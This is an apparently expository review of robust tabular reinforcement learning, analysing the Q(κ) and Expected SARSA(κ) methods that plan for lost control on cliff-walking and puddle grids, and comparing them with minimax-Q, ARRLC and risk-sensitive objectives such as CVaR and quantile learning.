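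An attacker is the most pessimistic assumption. If the other controller is a fault that picks every action with equal probability, the value becomes

V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ × (average of Q(s, a) over all actions).

This is Expected SARSA's formula with ε = κ, because an ε-greedy policy mixes the best action with random ones in the same way. The average entry in column 5 is −34.5, which gives 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−34.5) = −9.75, as in the table. Expected SARSA therefore already prepares the agent for random failures that occur at the same rate as its exploration.

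Because κ and ε are separate settings, a Q(κ) agent can explore on 1% of its steps, or none, and still plan for failures on 10%, whereas an Expected SARSA agent loses its caution when it stops exploring. However, Q(κ) is off-policy and makes no allowance for the agent's own exploration, so with a very small κ it learns the edge route and falls about as often as Q-learning during training.

Replacing the average with the minimum makes the agent more cautious because a single fatal action contributes only a fraction of the average. In column 5, a random failure lowers the expected return by 27.5 and an attack lowers it by 106, nearly four times as much. If one of twelve actions were fatal, the ratio would be closer to twelve. The choice between average and minimum makes little difference in a cell where no action does much harm. One row up, for example, the greedy values are −8, −8, −10 and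 −10, and the cell is worth −8.1 with random failures and −8.2 with attacks.

### How large κ has to be

At κ = 0.1 the edge is clearly a bad route, but a much smaller value is enough to change the agent's path. An attack in the edge row lowers the return by as much as a slip over the edge, 106.5 on average, so the threshold is the same as for slips. The edge and middle routes are equally good when

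10 × κ × 106.5 = 2,

which gives κ ≈ 0.0019, or roughly 0.002. The start cell is equally dangerous on both routes and drops out of the comparison. Attacks in the middle row usually waste a couple of steps, which barely changes the result.

This threshold is a quarter of the ε at which exploration makes the edge a bad route, because an attack always causes the fatal move and a random step causes it one time in four. For a cliff of n cells and a penalty of D, the threshold is about 2/(nD). It applies to an agent choosing its route from the beginning. An agent already in column 9 of the edge row has only one more dangerous cell ahead, so turning up is worthwhile only if κ is above about 0.018.

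The top row becomes the best route at a higher threshold, κ ≈ 0.043. A fall from the middle row takes two consecutive attacks, which have a probability of κ², so the top row is worth another two steps once 10 × κ² × 106.5 exceeds 2. The best route is therefore along the top at κ = 0.1, the setting Klima and colleagues use in most of their experiments.

### Losing one of two agents

On the puddle grid, where an attack takes over only one of the two agents steering the robot, the value of a state has three parts: the best joint action if nobody is attacked, and a worst case for each agent while its partner still tries to do well. With a₁ and a₂ for the two agents' actions, two-agent Q(κ) uses

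V(s) = (1 − κ) max max Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min₁ max₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min₂ max₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂),

where the subscripts show whose action each operation chooses. Two-agent Expected SARSA(κ) replaces each maximum with an average over the ε-greedy policy of whichever agents are still in control.

The order of the minimum and maximum matters. Suppose a puddle lies diagonally below and to the right of the robot, and the table contains these joint Q-values:

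| | Horizontal agent: right | Horizontal agent: stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Vertical agent: stay** | −4 | −5 |
| **Vertical agent: down** | −104 | −6 |

The plan is for the vertical agent to stay and the horizontal agent to move right, which is worth −4. If an attacker takes over the vertical agent and the horizontal agent keeps to the plan, the robot ends up in the puddle, which is worth −104. But the formula, read in the usual way, uses the horizontal agent's best reply to each vertical move. The best reply to "down" is "stay", so the worst case is only −6. At κ = 0.1, the state is worth −4.15 by the formula and −9.05 if the partner keeps to the plan.

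Klima and colleagues note that their attacker knows everything and moves last, an assumption that fits the second figure better than the formula they print. The two agents act at the same time, so the partner could give its best reply only if it noticed the attack before moving. Expected SARSA(κ) avoids this problem because it averages over what the partner would do anyway.

### Convergence as κ goes to zero

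Klima and colleagues prove two convergence results. One shows that if the learner lowers κ to zero during training, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary optimal values that Q-learning finds. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions and bounded rewards. For each state-action pair, the step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as they do when the nth update uses 1/n. For Expected SARSA(κ), exploration must also meet the GLIE condition.

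The idea is to treat the κ term as an error that dies away. The Q(κ) target is lower than the Q-learning target by γκ times the gap between the best and worst entries in the next state. If no entry in the table is wrong by more than d, the expected target is wrong by at most

γ × d + γ × κ × (largest gap between best and worst entries in any state).

With γ = 0.9, d = 50 and a largest gap of 106, the bound is 54.5 at κ = 0.1. This is larger than d, so the update may not reduce the error. At κ = 0.001, the bound is about 45.1. As κ shrinks toward zero, the bound approaches γ × d, and repeated updates bring the error down to zero.

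An agent trained this way is cautious only for a while. Once κ falls below about 0.0019, the route along the edge is again the best under the update target, and a learner that keeps exploring will eventually return to it. This suits a designer who expects loss of control only during training, but that is not the situation that motivates the method.

### Convergence at a fixed κ

The other result is that when κ stays constant, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) converge to a different set of values, which are optimal for an agent that loses control at rate κ. Expected SARSA(κ) needs a fixed ε too, and its values also account for exploration at rate ε. Klima and colleagues conjecture that it might converge when ε decreases, but they leave the question open. The same result holds for the two-agent versions if the agents share their information and a single table.

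The proof uses a framework that Szepesvári and Littman developed in 1997 for Markov decision processes with unusual ways of valuing the next state. It mainly requires the valuation rule to be a non-expansion, meaning that if no entry differs by more than some amount between two tables, the resulting state values differ by no more than that amount. For example, the column-5 entries are −7, −9, −9 and −113 in one table, and each differs by 3 from the entries −10, −12, −12 and −110 in a second table. Under Q(κ), the cell's value is −17.6 with the first table and −20 with the second, a difference of 2.4.

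Taking a maximum or a minimum never enlarges the largest difference between two tables of values, and neither does taking a weighted average of the maximum and minimum. Klima and colleagues cite this for any linear combination, but it requires weights like theirs, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. Doubling the maximum, for example, would double the difference. With such weights, the discount factor then shrinks the difference. If γ is 0.9, each full round of updates brings any two tables at least 10% closer together, so all tables approach the same fixed point. Standard results on stochastic approximation extend this from full rounds to single sampled steps.

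### Episodes without discounting

Both proofs require γ to be less than 1, but Klima and colleagues set γ = 1 in all their experiments. Without discounting, the κ-operator still doesn't enlarge differences between tables, but the proofs don't establish that it shrinks them.

In an undiscounted task, a proof that Q(κ) converges would have to rely on the end of the episode, where the value is fixed at zero. It would require at least one policy that finishes with probability 1 whatever the attacker does. It would also require every way of never finishing to have a return of minus infinity, so that the agent cannot gain by stalling.

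The cliff grid appears to meet both conditions for any fixed κ below 1. The goal is at most 14 steps from any cell, and at κ = 0.1 the chance of 14 steps without an attack is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. An agent heading for the goal has at least this chance of reaching it in every 14 steps, so it eventually finishes. An agent that never finishes loses at least 1 per step, so its total loss grows without limit. The argument is simpler for Expected SARSA(κ), because an agent that explores at a fixed rate has some chance of reaching the goal by random moves under any policy. At κ = 1 the attacker always has control and can keep the agent from the goal forever, so the values have no lower limit.

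The conditions can fail in other tasks. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that some games have no optimal strategy without discounting, because postponing a risky move is always better. The penalty of 1 per step prevents this in the cliff task. If ordinary steps carried no penalty, an agent in the top row might have no reason to come down to the goal.

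Another way to do without discounting is to limit the length of the episode. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) value each state by the same mixture of maximum and minimum as Q(κ), but in an episode of exactly H steps. They start at the last step and calculate each earlier step's values from those of the step after it, which requires no contraction. The learner therefore needs separate values for each step of the episode. With H = 100, the limit in their experiments, the cliff table grows from 148 entries to 14,800.

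Liu and colleagues also bound how much experience their algorithm, ARRLC, needs, and note that the κ methods have no such guarantee. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ARRLC needs on the order of SAH³/δ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to get within δ of the best robust return when δ is small enough. No algorithm can improve on that order for every task of that size. ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic table of value estimates, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. ARRLC converged faster than the κ method in their cliff-walking comparison, but it executes its adversary's actions during training, so it has to learn in a simulator where falls do no harm.

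### Pessimism as a setting

Sixteen years before the κ methods, Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning. Its target, as García and Fernández give it, is

r + γ [(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)],

which is the Q(κ) target with β in place of κ. (The survey's version of the full update leaves out the subtraction of the old estimate, presumably by mistake, since without it the estimates would never settle.) Klima and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and present Q(κ) as one case of a more general operator, which can also represent random faults, several controllers at once, and a risk that varies from state to state.

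Gaskett's β sets a compromise between the optimism of Q-learning at β = 0 and full pessimism at β = 1, while κ is a probability that someone could, in principle, measure. A setting of 0.5 therefore looks moderate as a compromise but extreme as a probability, because it means losing control on half of all steps on average to an opponent that always chooses the worst move. In column 5 this setting gives a value of −60, and it is about 260 times the threshold at which walking along the edge of the textbook cliff stops being worthwhile.

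Gaskett tested his method on a cliff where moves had partly random results. He compared it with Heger's Q̂-learning, which keeps the lowest target so far for each action. According to García and Fernández, he found Q̂-learning so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. At β = 0.5 his own method was just as pessimistic, though its agent sometimes reached the goal. One would expect this result from an agent that plans for sabotage on half its steps, and it is weak evidence of how the method performs with β near 0.01.

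### An opponent with moves of its own

Minimax-Q, the method in Littman's 1994 paper, also combines a maximum with a minimum, but for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent has its own set of actions and moves at the same time as the agent, on every step. The table therefore needs an entry Q(s, a, o) for each pair of actions, where o is the opponent's. The value of a state is the best expected return the agent can guarantee by choosing its action at random with suitable probabilities:

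V(s) = max over π of [min over o of Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a, o)].

The agent may have to randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors, because an opponent can beat any predictable choice. Finding the best probabilities requires solving a small optimisation problem, a linear program, at every update.

Littman tested the method on a simple soccer game played on a 4 × 5 grid. He froze each learned policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The policies from ordinary Q-learning won no games against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%, short of the 50% that a fully learned policy should guarantee.

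The κ methods need neither the larger table nor the linear program, because only one controller acts at a time. With the agent choosing a and the attacker choosing o, the expected value is

(1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Q(s, o).

The agent's choice affects only the left-hand term, which it maximizes, and the attacker's choice affects only the right-hand term, which it minimizes. Neither therefore gains by guessing what the other will do. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole episodes, where there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic.

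Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed the same model in the same year as the κ methods. Their adversary takes control with a fixed probability and performs the worst possible action, and they treat the result as a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues note that the basic algorithm in that work repeatedly solves for each side's best policy, so it needs to know the rewards and transition probabilities. The κ methods instead learn from the agent's own steps and need a model only of the failures.

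### What the designer has to supply

That model has two parts: what happens when control fails, and how often. The learner doesn't estimate either from experience.

The kind of failure can matter as much as its probability. With κ = 0.1, the value in column 5 stays at −7 if the motor jams and always drives the agent right. It falls to −7.2 if the motor always drives the agent up, to −9.75 if the actions are random, and to −17.6 if the motor always drives the agent down, which is the same value as with an attacker. A designer who doesn't know the type of fault can use the minimum to be safe, but the agent may then take long detours to avoid accidents that the actual fault could never cause.

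Some failures alter every action slightly instead of occasionally taking over completely. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) covers an adversary that can change every action by a small, bounded amount. Such small changes are impossible on a grid, where the agent moves one whole cell at a time. In Sutton's continuous puddle world, the adversary might shift each move by up to 0.01. An agent that corrects its course after every step can then stay dry by keeping a small distance from the puddles, but no fixed distance is enough if the agent can lose control completely for several steps.

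Persistent faults are a problem for the κ methods too, because their target assumes that control is lost independently at each state. Suppose that control is lost on 1% of steps. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing control on all of the next three steps is one in a million, so the top row of the cliff grid is very safe. If each fault instead lasts three steps, faults must begin on about one step in 300 to affect the same share of steps, and any one of them can carry the agent from the top row over the cliff. Even with the right κ, the designer would get a policy based on far too low an estimate of the danger. Klima and colleagues suggest extending the method to attacks that last several steps, with rules for when they begin and end.

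Even with the correct κ and the correct fault, the update can count the risk of failure twice if the learner doesn't know which action the system executed. When a fault replaces "right" with "down" and the learner attributes the fall to "right", the entry for "right" already includes that risk, and the κ term adds it again. On the cliff, this would roughly halve the threshold, to about one failure in a thousand steps.

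Measuring a probability as small as 0.002 by observing the agent is slow. A designer would more likely rely on failure records for the components, though there may be no records for a deliberate attacker. On the cliff, overestimating the probability does less harm than underestimating it. An agent that plans for κ = 0.1 when control never fails takes the top row and loses 4 points of return per episode. If it plans for no failures and an attacker takes over on a tenth of its steps, it has only a 31% chance of getting along the edge without a fall, and it falls about 2.2 times for every time it reaches the goal.

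## How the κ methods performed on both tasks

Klima and colleagues compared Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) with Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA in three experiments, each run on both the cliff and the 6 × 6 puddle grid. The κ methods had their clearest advantage early in training, under attack, and on the puddle grid. On the cliff, Expected SARSA often matched them, and SARSA sometimes did too.

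| Question | Attacks during training | κ | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much return do the methods collect while learning? | in one of three settings | 0.1 | 0 or 0.1 |
| How well do the trained policies withstand attacks? | none | equal to the true attack probability | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| What happens if κ is wrong? | none | 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.2 |

All the methods explored at ε = 0.1 during training. The results appear almost entirely in graphs, so the rankings are more reliable than values read off the graphs.

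### Return during training

Klima and colleagues' training experiment repeats a 2009 measurement by van Seijen and colleagues. It averages early return over 100 episodes and 300 trials, and converged return over 100,000 episodes and 10 trials. Klima and colleagues ran it at a range of step sizes in three settings. In the deterministic setting, the agent's chosen action always happens. In the second setting, a random action replaces the chosen one on 10% of steps, and in the third, an attack replaces it equally often.

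Every method's return was lower in the random setting than in the deterministic one, and lower still under attack. The κ methods had the best early return, most clearly under attack. After long training, they beat Q-learning and SARSA, and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

An early lead for the κ methods makes sense on the cliff-walking task, because after a fall the κ term steers the agent away from the edge in far fewer updates than Expected SARSA needs.

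The tie with Expected SARSA after long training is also unsurprising. Without attacks, κ = 0.1 sends the agent along the top row, and Expected SARSA sends it along the middle row. An agent that explores loses only about one more point per episode on the top row, because fewer falls partly offset the extra distance. That difference is too small to see on the cliff graph, whose return axis extends down to −250.

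The converged results under attack are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't say which action the learner updates when an attack replaces its choice. If it updates the executed action, Q-learning can ignore the attacks, just as it ignores its own exploratory falls, and it stays on the edge. If it updates the chosen action, losses from attacks lower that action's value, and Q-learning learns to keep away from the edge without any κ term. Q(κ) would then count the risk twice. The κ methods' advantage over Q-learning means more in the second case, because Q-learning could also learn about the attacks.

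The early averages are also less precise than the 2009 averages because they come from 300 trials rather than 50,000 runs. If the spread between runs is the same, their confidence intervals are about 13 times as wide.

An earlier study suggests that Q(κ) does not always learn quickly. In 2018, Klima and colleagues trained each method on a 10 × 10 puddle grid for between 1,000 and 10,000 episodes, then tested it under attack. Q-learning and Q(κ) improved more slowly than SARSA, Expected SARSA and Expected SARSA(κ), although the κ methods ended up ahead. The 2018 study scored the policy after training, whereas the later one scored the agent while it explored. The 2018 grid also had a penalty of 1,000 for a puddle. Still, a designer limited to a short training run has some reason to prefer Expected SARSA(κ) to Q(κ).

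### Attacks on trained policies

To test finished policies, Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks, at a step size of 0.1. They then ran 50,000 test episodes at each of seven attack probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2, and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. The step size is a fair choice because SARSA does best on the cliff at 0.1 after long training.

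The agents presumably didn't explore during the tests, though the paper doesn't specify this. The best returns on the cliff graph are near −14, while an agent exploring at ε = 0.1 averages about −21 even on the middle row, with harmless detours included.

In the cliff-walking task, the κ methods performed well overall compared with the other methods, but Expected SARSA or SARSA did about as well at some attack probabilities. The expected return of each route explains much of this result. The table gives these returns for a greedy agent, assuming that every attack causes the most harmful move and that a fall sends the agent back to the start.

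| Attack probability | Edge | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −14.2 | −15.1 | −17.1 |
| 0.01 | −25.4 | −16.4 | −18.4 |
| 0.05 | −94 | −25.5 | −25.2 |
| 0.1 | −250 | −47 | −38 |
| 0.2 | about −1,200 | −163 | −95 |

Q-learning takes the edge route in every row of the table, and Expected SARSA takes the middle route. Q(κ) can take the best route in each row because κ equals the true attack probability. Its advantage over Expected SARSA is about one point when that probability is 0.001, zero at 0.01 and close to zero at 0.05. The advantage is large only at 0.1 and above.

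SARSA's noisy updates sometimes push it up to the top row, which is the right place to be when attacks are frequent. That may be why it sometimes performs about as well as the κ methods. Its confidence intervals were wide, and Klima and colleagues report that it learned different paths at different step sizes.

But the cliff graph doesn't quite fit the stated rules. Its return axis ends at about −90, so Q-learning's expected return of −1,200 at an attack probability of 0.2 would be far off the scale. A fall may have ended the test episode, as it did in both of the group's 2018 studies. At that probability, an agent on the edge would then average about −97, and one on the top row about −58. The three routes would rank in the same order, but the gap between best and worst would shrink from more than 1,000 points to about 40. If falls did end test episodes, the graph greatly understates how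 much an agent on the edge would lose under the paper's rules.

The comparison also gives the κ methods information that the baselines lack. Each point on a κ curve comes from a policy trained for exactly that attack probability, whereas each baseline uses the same kind of policy for all seven probabilities. This is a reasonable test of κ's intended use, since the designer is supposed to know the risk, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the update's form from the benefit of knowing the attack probability.

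Giving Expected SARSA the same information as Q(κ) could show whether the benefit comes from planning for the right amount of danger or from taking the minimum. On the cliff, a random move is fatal one time in four, so an Expected SARSA target calculated with ε = 0.4 puts the same weight on the fatal move as Q(κ) does at κ = 0.1. The agent could still explore with ε = 0.1 while it learned. If this version did as well as Q(κ), taking the minimum would add little.

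### Why the number of routes matters

On the puddle grid, the κ methods clearly beat the baselines, and Q(κ) did best at every attack probability tested. Klima and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two tasks to the number of routes available. The cliff has few short, safe routes, so different methods often take the same one and get the same return even when their Q-values differ.

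The tasks also differ in how many extra steps a safer path takes. Using the cliff's middle row takes two extra steps, which aren't worthwhile at an attack probability of 0.001, so the best robust policy is the same one that Q-learning finds. On the puddle grid, a safer path can be just as short, so any κ above zero can be enough to favor it.

In Klima's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability*, which repeats the three experiments, Q-learning learns a path of length 6. Q(κ)'s path at κ = 0.01 is equally long but runs farther from the puddles, and at κ = 0.1 its length rises to 8. In a related 2018 study by Klima and colleagues, with a penalty of 1,000 for each puddle, a safer path of length 6 already appears at κ = 0.001.

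Expected SARSA can also break such ties because it accounts for random moves. But it accounts for the same amount of randomness whatever the attack probability, and spreads it over twelve joint actions, of which perhaps only one or two lead into a puddle. It can therefore be too cautious when attacks are very rare and not cautious enough when they are common.

This may also explain why Q(κ) did better than Expected SARSA(κ) in these tests. Expected SARSA(κ) accounts for both attacks and its own exploration, and if exploration was off during the tests, accounting for it was unnecessary. The ranking could well be different in a system that keeps exploring after deployment.

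### Whose table the attacker uses

Klima and colleagues define an attack as executing the action with the lowest Q-value in the learner's own table. They don't say outright that each baseline faced an attacker built from its own table, but that is the natural reading, and it means the methods did not all face the same attacker.

An attacker who relies on the learner's table shares its mistakes. In the middle row of the cliff, for example, Q-learning's table gives −8 for right and down, and −10 for up and left. The attacker would choose up or left, because the table assigns no penalty for being on the edge. Q(κ)'s table gives the edge a much lower value, so its attacker can plan two attacks ahead, and would push the agent down to the edge, where a second attack can send it over.

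On the cliff this hardly helps Q-learning, because its agent walks along the edge, where one push sends it over, and the attacker can correctly read the fatal move from its table. It could help more on the puddle grid, where an attacker using Q-learning's table might miss a chance to move the robot next to a puddle. SARSA probably benefits the most, because its table is unstable. If the table gives a harmless move too low a value, the attacker wastes an attack on it.

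If using separate attackers has any effect, it should therefore make the baselines look better than they are. This choice is unlikely to explain the κ methods' lead on the puddle grid, but it could partly explain SARSA's good results on the cliff.

In the 2018 study of the 10 × 10 grid, each of the two agents could only move or stay, so an attack on one simply reversed its choice, and the table made almost no difference. Klima and colleagues averaged over 100 runs and found that Q(κ) had the best return, both at attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 and in a second test that went up to 0.9. Expected SARSA(κ) also beat all the baselines. The margin over SARSA can't have been large, though, since they list increasing it as an aim for future work.

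### When κ is wrong

A designer will rarely know the true attack probability, so Klima and colleagues also tested the κ methods with κ fixed at 0.1 while the true probability varied from 0.025 to 0.2. The κ methods still beat the baselines in most cases. On the cliff they did about as well as SARSA, though SARSA's results again varied widely. On the puddle grid they beat every baseline. Klima and colleagues conclude that the methods can produce a more robust policy even when the estimated probability is inaccurate, provided the error is small.

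That limit is justified because the experiment only tested true probabilities from a quarter of κ to twice κ, and someone estimating the chance of a rare attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The experiment also doesn't test the most likely mistake, preparing for attacks that almost never come.

The 2018 studies covered a wider range, from 0.001 to 0.2, and the results were less favourable. On the 6 × 6 grid with a penalty of 1,000, Klima and colleagues found that Q(κ) with κ = 0.01 beat the baselines up to an attack probability of 0.05. With κ = 0.1, it beat them only at attack probabilities of 0.1 and above. The results on the 10 × 10 grid were similar. A baseline could therefore do better when κ was much higher than the true attack probability. The larger penalty probably contributed, because it makes Expected SARSA more cautious even without κ.

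The same thing should happen on the cliff. If the true probability is 0.01, an agent that plans for κ = 0.1 takes the top row and gets −18.4, when it could get −16.4 on the middle row.

In 2018, Klima and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the two agents couldn't communicate. Each agent kept its own table, assumed its partner would make its most frequent past move, and planned only for attacks on itself. With κ set to the true probability, Q(κ) again did much better than Q-learning. With κ fixed at 0.01, both κ methods performed about as well as Expected SARSA, and with κ fixed at 0.1, Expected SARSA(κ) beat all the baselines. SARSA often failed to reach the goal, and even the best quarter of its runs did much worse than the κ methods. An appendix shows that SARSA's TD errors had not settled after 300,000 episodes.

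### Return and falls

Klima and colleagues report only average return for their 2019 experiments, so readers can't tell whether the κ methods' higher early return came from fewer falls or from shorter paths. Readers could calculate the number of falls from the average episode length, but the paper doesn't include that either, and Klima's thesis adds no fall counts.

The 2018 studies count how often the trained robot entered puddles. On the 10 × 10 grid with an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) had a better return than the baselines but entered puddles more often than some of them. Klima and colleagues take this to mean that Q(κ) avoids unnecessarily safe paths when attacks are very rare.

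The κ methods are the better choice when judged by expected return. An attack is equally likely to take over either agent, so the chance of an accident is 0.0005 in a cell where only one of the two agents can cause one. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for one extra step. A designer who wanted as few accidents as possible would instead choose one of the baselines.

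These counts describe the policy after training. The three papers and the thesis don't report how often the agent fell during training, so the only evidence that the κ methods reduce such falls is the better early return reported in 2019, which is indirect.

### Missing comparisons and later tests

Klima and colleagues compared the κ methods only with methods that make no allowance for attacks. They discuss two cautious alternatives, Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning and Littman's minimax-Q, but test neither. Leaving out Gaskett's method matters little because it has the same target as Q(κ). Testing minimax-Q would have been more informative, because it assumes an opponent who acts on every step. The comparison could have shown how much an agent loses by preparing for constant attacks when attacks are rare.

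There appears to be no published replication of the three experiments. The only later test found is a 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which their own algorithm, ARRLC, learned faster than a κ method. They used the 4 × 12 cliff, set the assumed probability of losing control to 0.2 during training, and averaged each learned policy's return over 100 test episodes.

Their disturbances did not depend on any agent's Q-values. Some tests replaced the agent's choice with a random action, and others always replaced it with a step down. This removes the problem of separate attackers, but a constant step down is milder than a real attack at the start cell, where it only pushes the agent against the outer wall. An attacker would move the agent right, into the cliff.

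The test provides little evidence about whether the original rankings hold. Liu and colleagues compared ARRLC with the κ method and with a learner that makes no allowance for disturbances, but they didn't compare the latter two with each other. They also don't specify whether they used Q(κ) or Expected SARSA(κ), or at what step size. These choices can greatly affect how fast a κ method learns, so the result is better evidence that ARRLC learns quickly than that the κ methods are slow.

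## Giving bad outcomes more weight than the average does

The κ methods change the probability of disaster used in the update, but they still aim for the highest average return. An agent with that aim is risk-neutral. Suppose a safe route always returns −17, while a shorter one returns −13 but has a 3% chance of a fall, which lowers the return to −113. The shorter route averages −16, so the agent takes it and falls about 30 times in a thousand episodes. More training won't change this, because the agent's estimates are already correct. A designer who finds 30 falls unacceptable has to change the objective or the penalty.

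Maximising the average can still make an agent cautious if a catastrophe is final. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that moves along a line of whole numbers and stops for good at zero. On each step it can gain 1 for certain, or take a gamble that gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, yet a risk-neutral agent does best to refuse it in the 30 positions nearest zero, where losing would also end all its future gains. In the textbook cliff task, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so the agent loses little beyond the penalty and has less reason to be cautious when maximising the average.

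### Three ways to measure the bad outcomes

Suppose the chance of a fall on the short route is now 5%. If 100 typical returns are sorted from worst to best, the first five are −113 and the other 95 are −13.

A quantile is the return at a given place in this order. The 10% quantile is the tenth-worst return, −13. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. At a level of 10%, it averages the ten worst of 100 returns, five of −113 and five of −13, which gives −63. At a level of 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

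An expectile is a balance point. The ordinary average is the number y at which the expected shortfall of returns below y equals the expected excess of returns above it. The expectile at level α weights the two sides differently:

(1 − α) × (expected shortfall below y) = α × (expected excess above y).

At α = 0.5, the expectile equals the average. At α = 0.05, a shortfall counts 19 times as much as an excess of the same size, and the short route's expectile is −63.

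| Measure | Safe route | Short route with a 5% chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −17 | −18 |
| 10% quantile | −17 | −13 |
| 1% quantile | −17 | −113 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −17 | −23 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −17 | −63 |
| Expectile, α = 0.05 | −17 | −63 |

The short route has the better 10% quantile, although even a risk-neutral agent would now reject it. A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so the 10% quantile would still be −13 even if the penalty for a fall were a million. CVaR and expectiles do depend on how bad those outcomes are. At a 3% chance of a fall, the short route has the better average return, but the worst 10% of its returns average −43, so an agent that maximises CVaR at the 10% level takes the safe route.

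### Learning a distribution of returns

A table of ordinary Q-values holds only average returns, which aren't enough to calculate any of these measures. One solution is to store an estimate of the whole distribution of returns for each state and action. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2010) extends TD learning to do this.

The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after it. The learner can therefore take its stored distribution for the next state, multiply the returns by γ, add the observed reward, and move the current state's distribution a little way towards the result. To keep the table small, it assumes a shape for each distribution and stores only the numbers that describe that shape.

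With a Gaussian, or bell curve, those numbers are the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Without discounting, the updates are

μ ← μ + α δ

σ ← σ + α (δ² + σ′² − σ²) / (2σ),

where δ is the gap between the TD target and μ, σ′ is the standard deviation stored for the next state, and α is again the step size. The update for the mean is ordinary TD learning. For the short route, the true mean is −18 and the true standard deviation is about 21.8. If the table holds these values and α is 0.1, a fall raises σ to about 41, while a safe crossing lowers it by about 1.

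The learner then reads the quantile off the fitted curve. It can't calculate a move's quantile from the quantiles of the next cells alone. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a cell where the return is always −13 or to a risky cell whose 10% quantile is −113. If the risky cell leads to a fall 15% of the time, the move leads to one 7.5% of the time, and its 10% quantile is −13. If the risky cell leads to a fall half the time, the move leads to one 25% of the time, and its 10% quantile is −113. The move's quantile changes even though the next cells have the same 10% quantiles in both cases.

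The assumed shape of the return distribution greatly affects the estimated quantiles. A Gaussian with the short route's mean and standard deviation has a 10% quantile of −46, compared with the true −13, and a 1% quantile of −69, compared with the true −113. It therefore overestimates how often moderately bad returns occur and underestimates how bad the worst ones are.

### The 18-state cliff

Morimura and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 3 grid beside a cliff. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 12 and returns the agent to the start. Falling gives a reward of −10 and leaves the agent where it was. Every other step gives 0. The task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.95.

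In typical runs with these rewards, the most likely path under Q-learning risked a fall, while the path of a Gaussian learner that maximised the 10% quantile avoided that risk. In a larger comparison, the penalty for a fall was random. It still averaged 10, but most penalties were smaller than that and a few were far larger. The agents trained for 300,000 steps, with ε decreasing steadily from 1 to 0. The table gives the results for the trained policies.

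| Method and target | Average return | 10% quantile | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 12.75 | 6.20 | −13.58 |
| Gaussian, 10% quantile | 10.00 | 6.58 | 2.50 |
| Gaussian, 30% quantile | 11.91 | 7.61 | −2.09 |
| Skewed Laplace, 10% quantile | 10.84 | 7.03 | 0.35 |
| Laplace, 10% quantile | 13.06 | 5.00 | −19.56 |
| Heger's Q̂-learning | −0.09 | 0.00 | −3.08 |

The Gaussian learner with the 10% target had an average return 2.75 points lower than Q-learning's, but its 1% quantile was 16 points higher. It barely improved the quantile it was trained to maximise, and the Gaussian learner with the 30% target did better on that measure. One would expect this from a curve that overstates moderately bad returns. Morimura and colleagues noticed the same tendency with the skewed Laplace distribution, a lopsided curve with heavier tails, and concluded that it overestimates the risk.

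The plain Laplace distribution had the opposite effect. Its update limits how far a single surprising reward can move the distribution's centre. Morimura and colleagues recommend it for protecting the learner from freak measurements, but it also limits how much the learner responds to a costly fall. The resulting policy had a worse 1% quantile than Q-learning's. Designers therefore need a different distribution for caution than for robustness to outliers.

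Heger's method, which plans for the worst target seen so far, got a return close to zero. An agent that stays away from both the cliff and the goal gets a return of zero.

### What a model of the environment has to preserve

Some agents first learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. For a risk-neutral agent, the model can be quite wrong, provided it gives every policy the right average return. If the short route carries a 3% chance of a fall and has an average return of −16, a model could leave out falls and give that route a certain return of −16. A risk-neutral planner would still choose correctly between this route and the longer one, which returns −17. A risk-averse planner would send the agent along the cliff because the model shows no risk of falling.

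Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model that matches only average returns is enough for planning only when the objective depends solely on the average. Their simplest example has one state and two actions. One action always gives zero. The other gives random rewards that average zero, and with γ = 0.5 its return is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so its worst 10% of returns average −1.8. A model in which both actions always give zero has the right averages, but a cautious planner using it has no reason to prefer the safe action.

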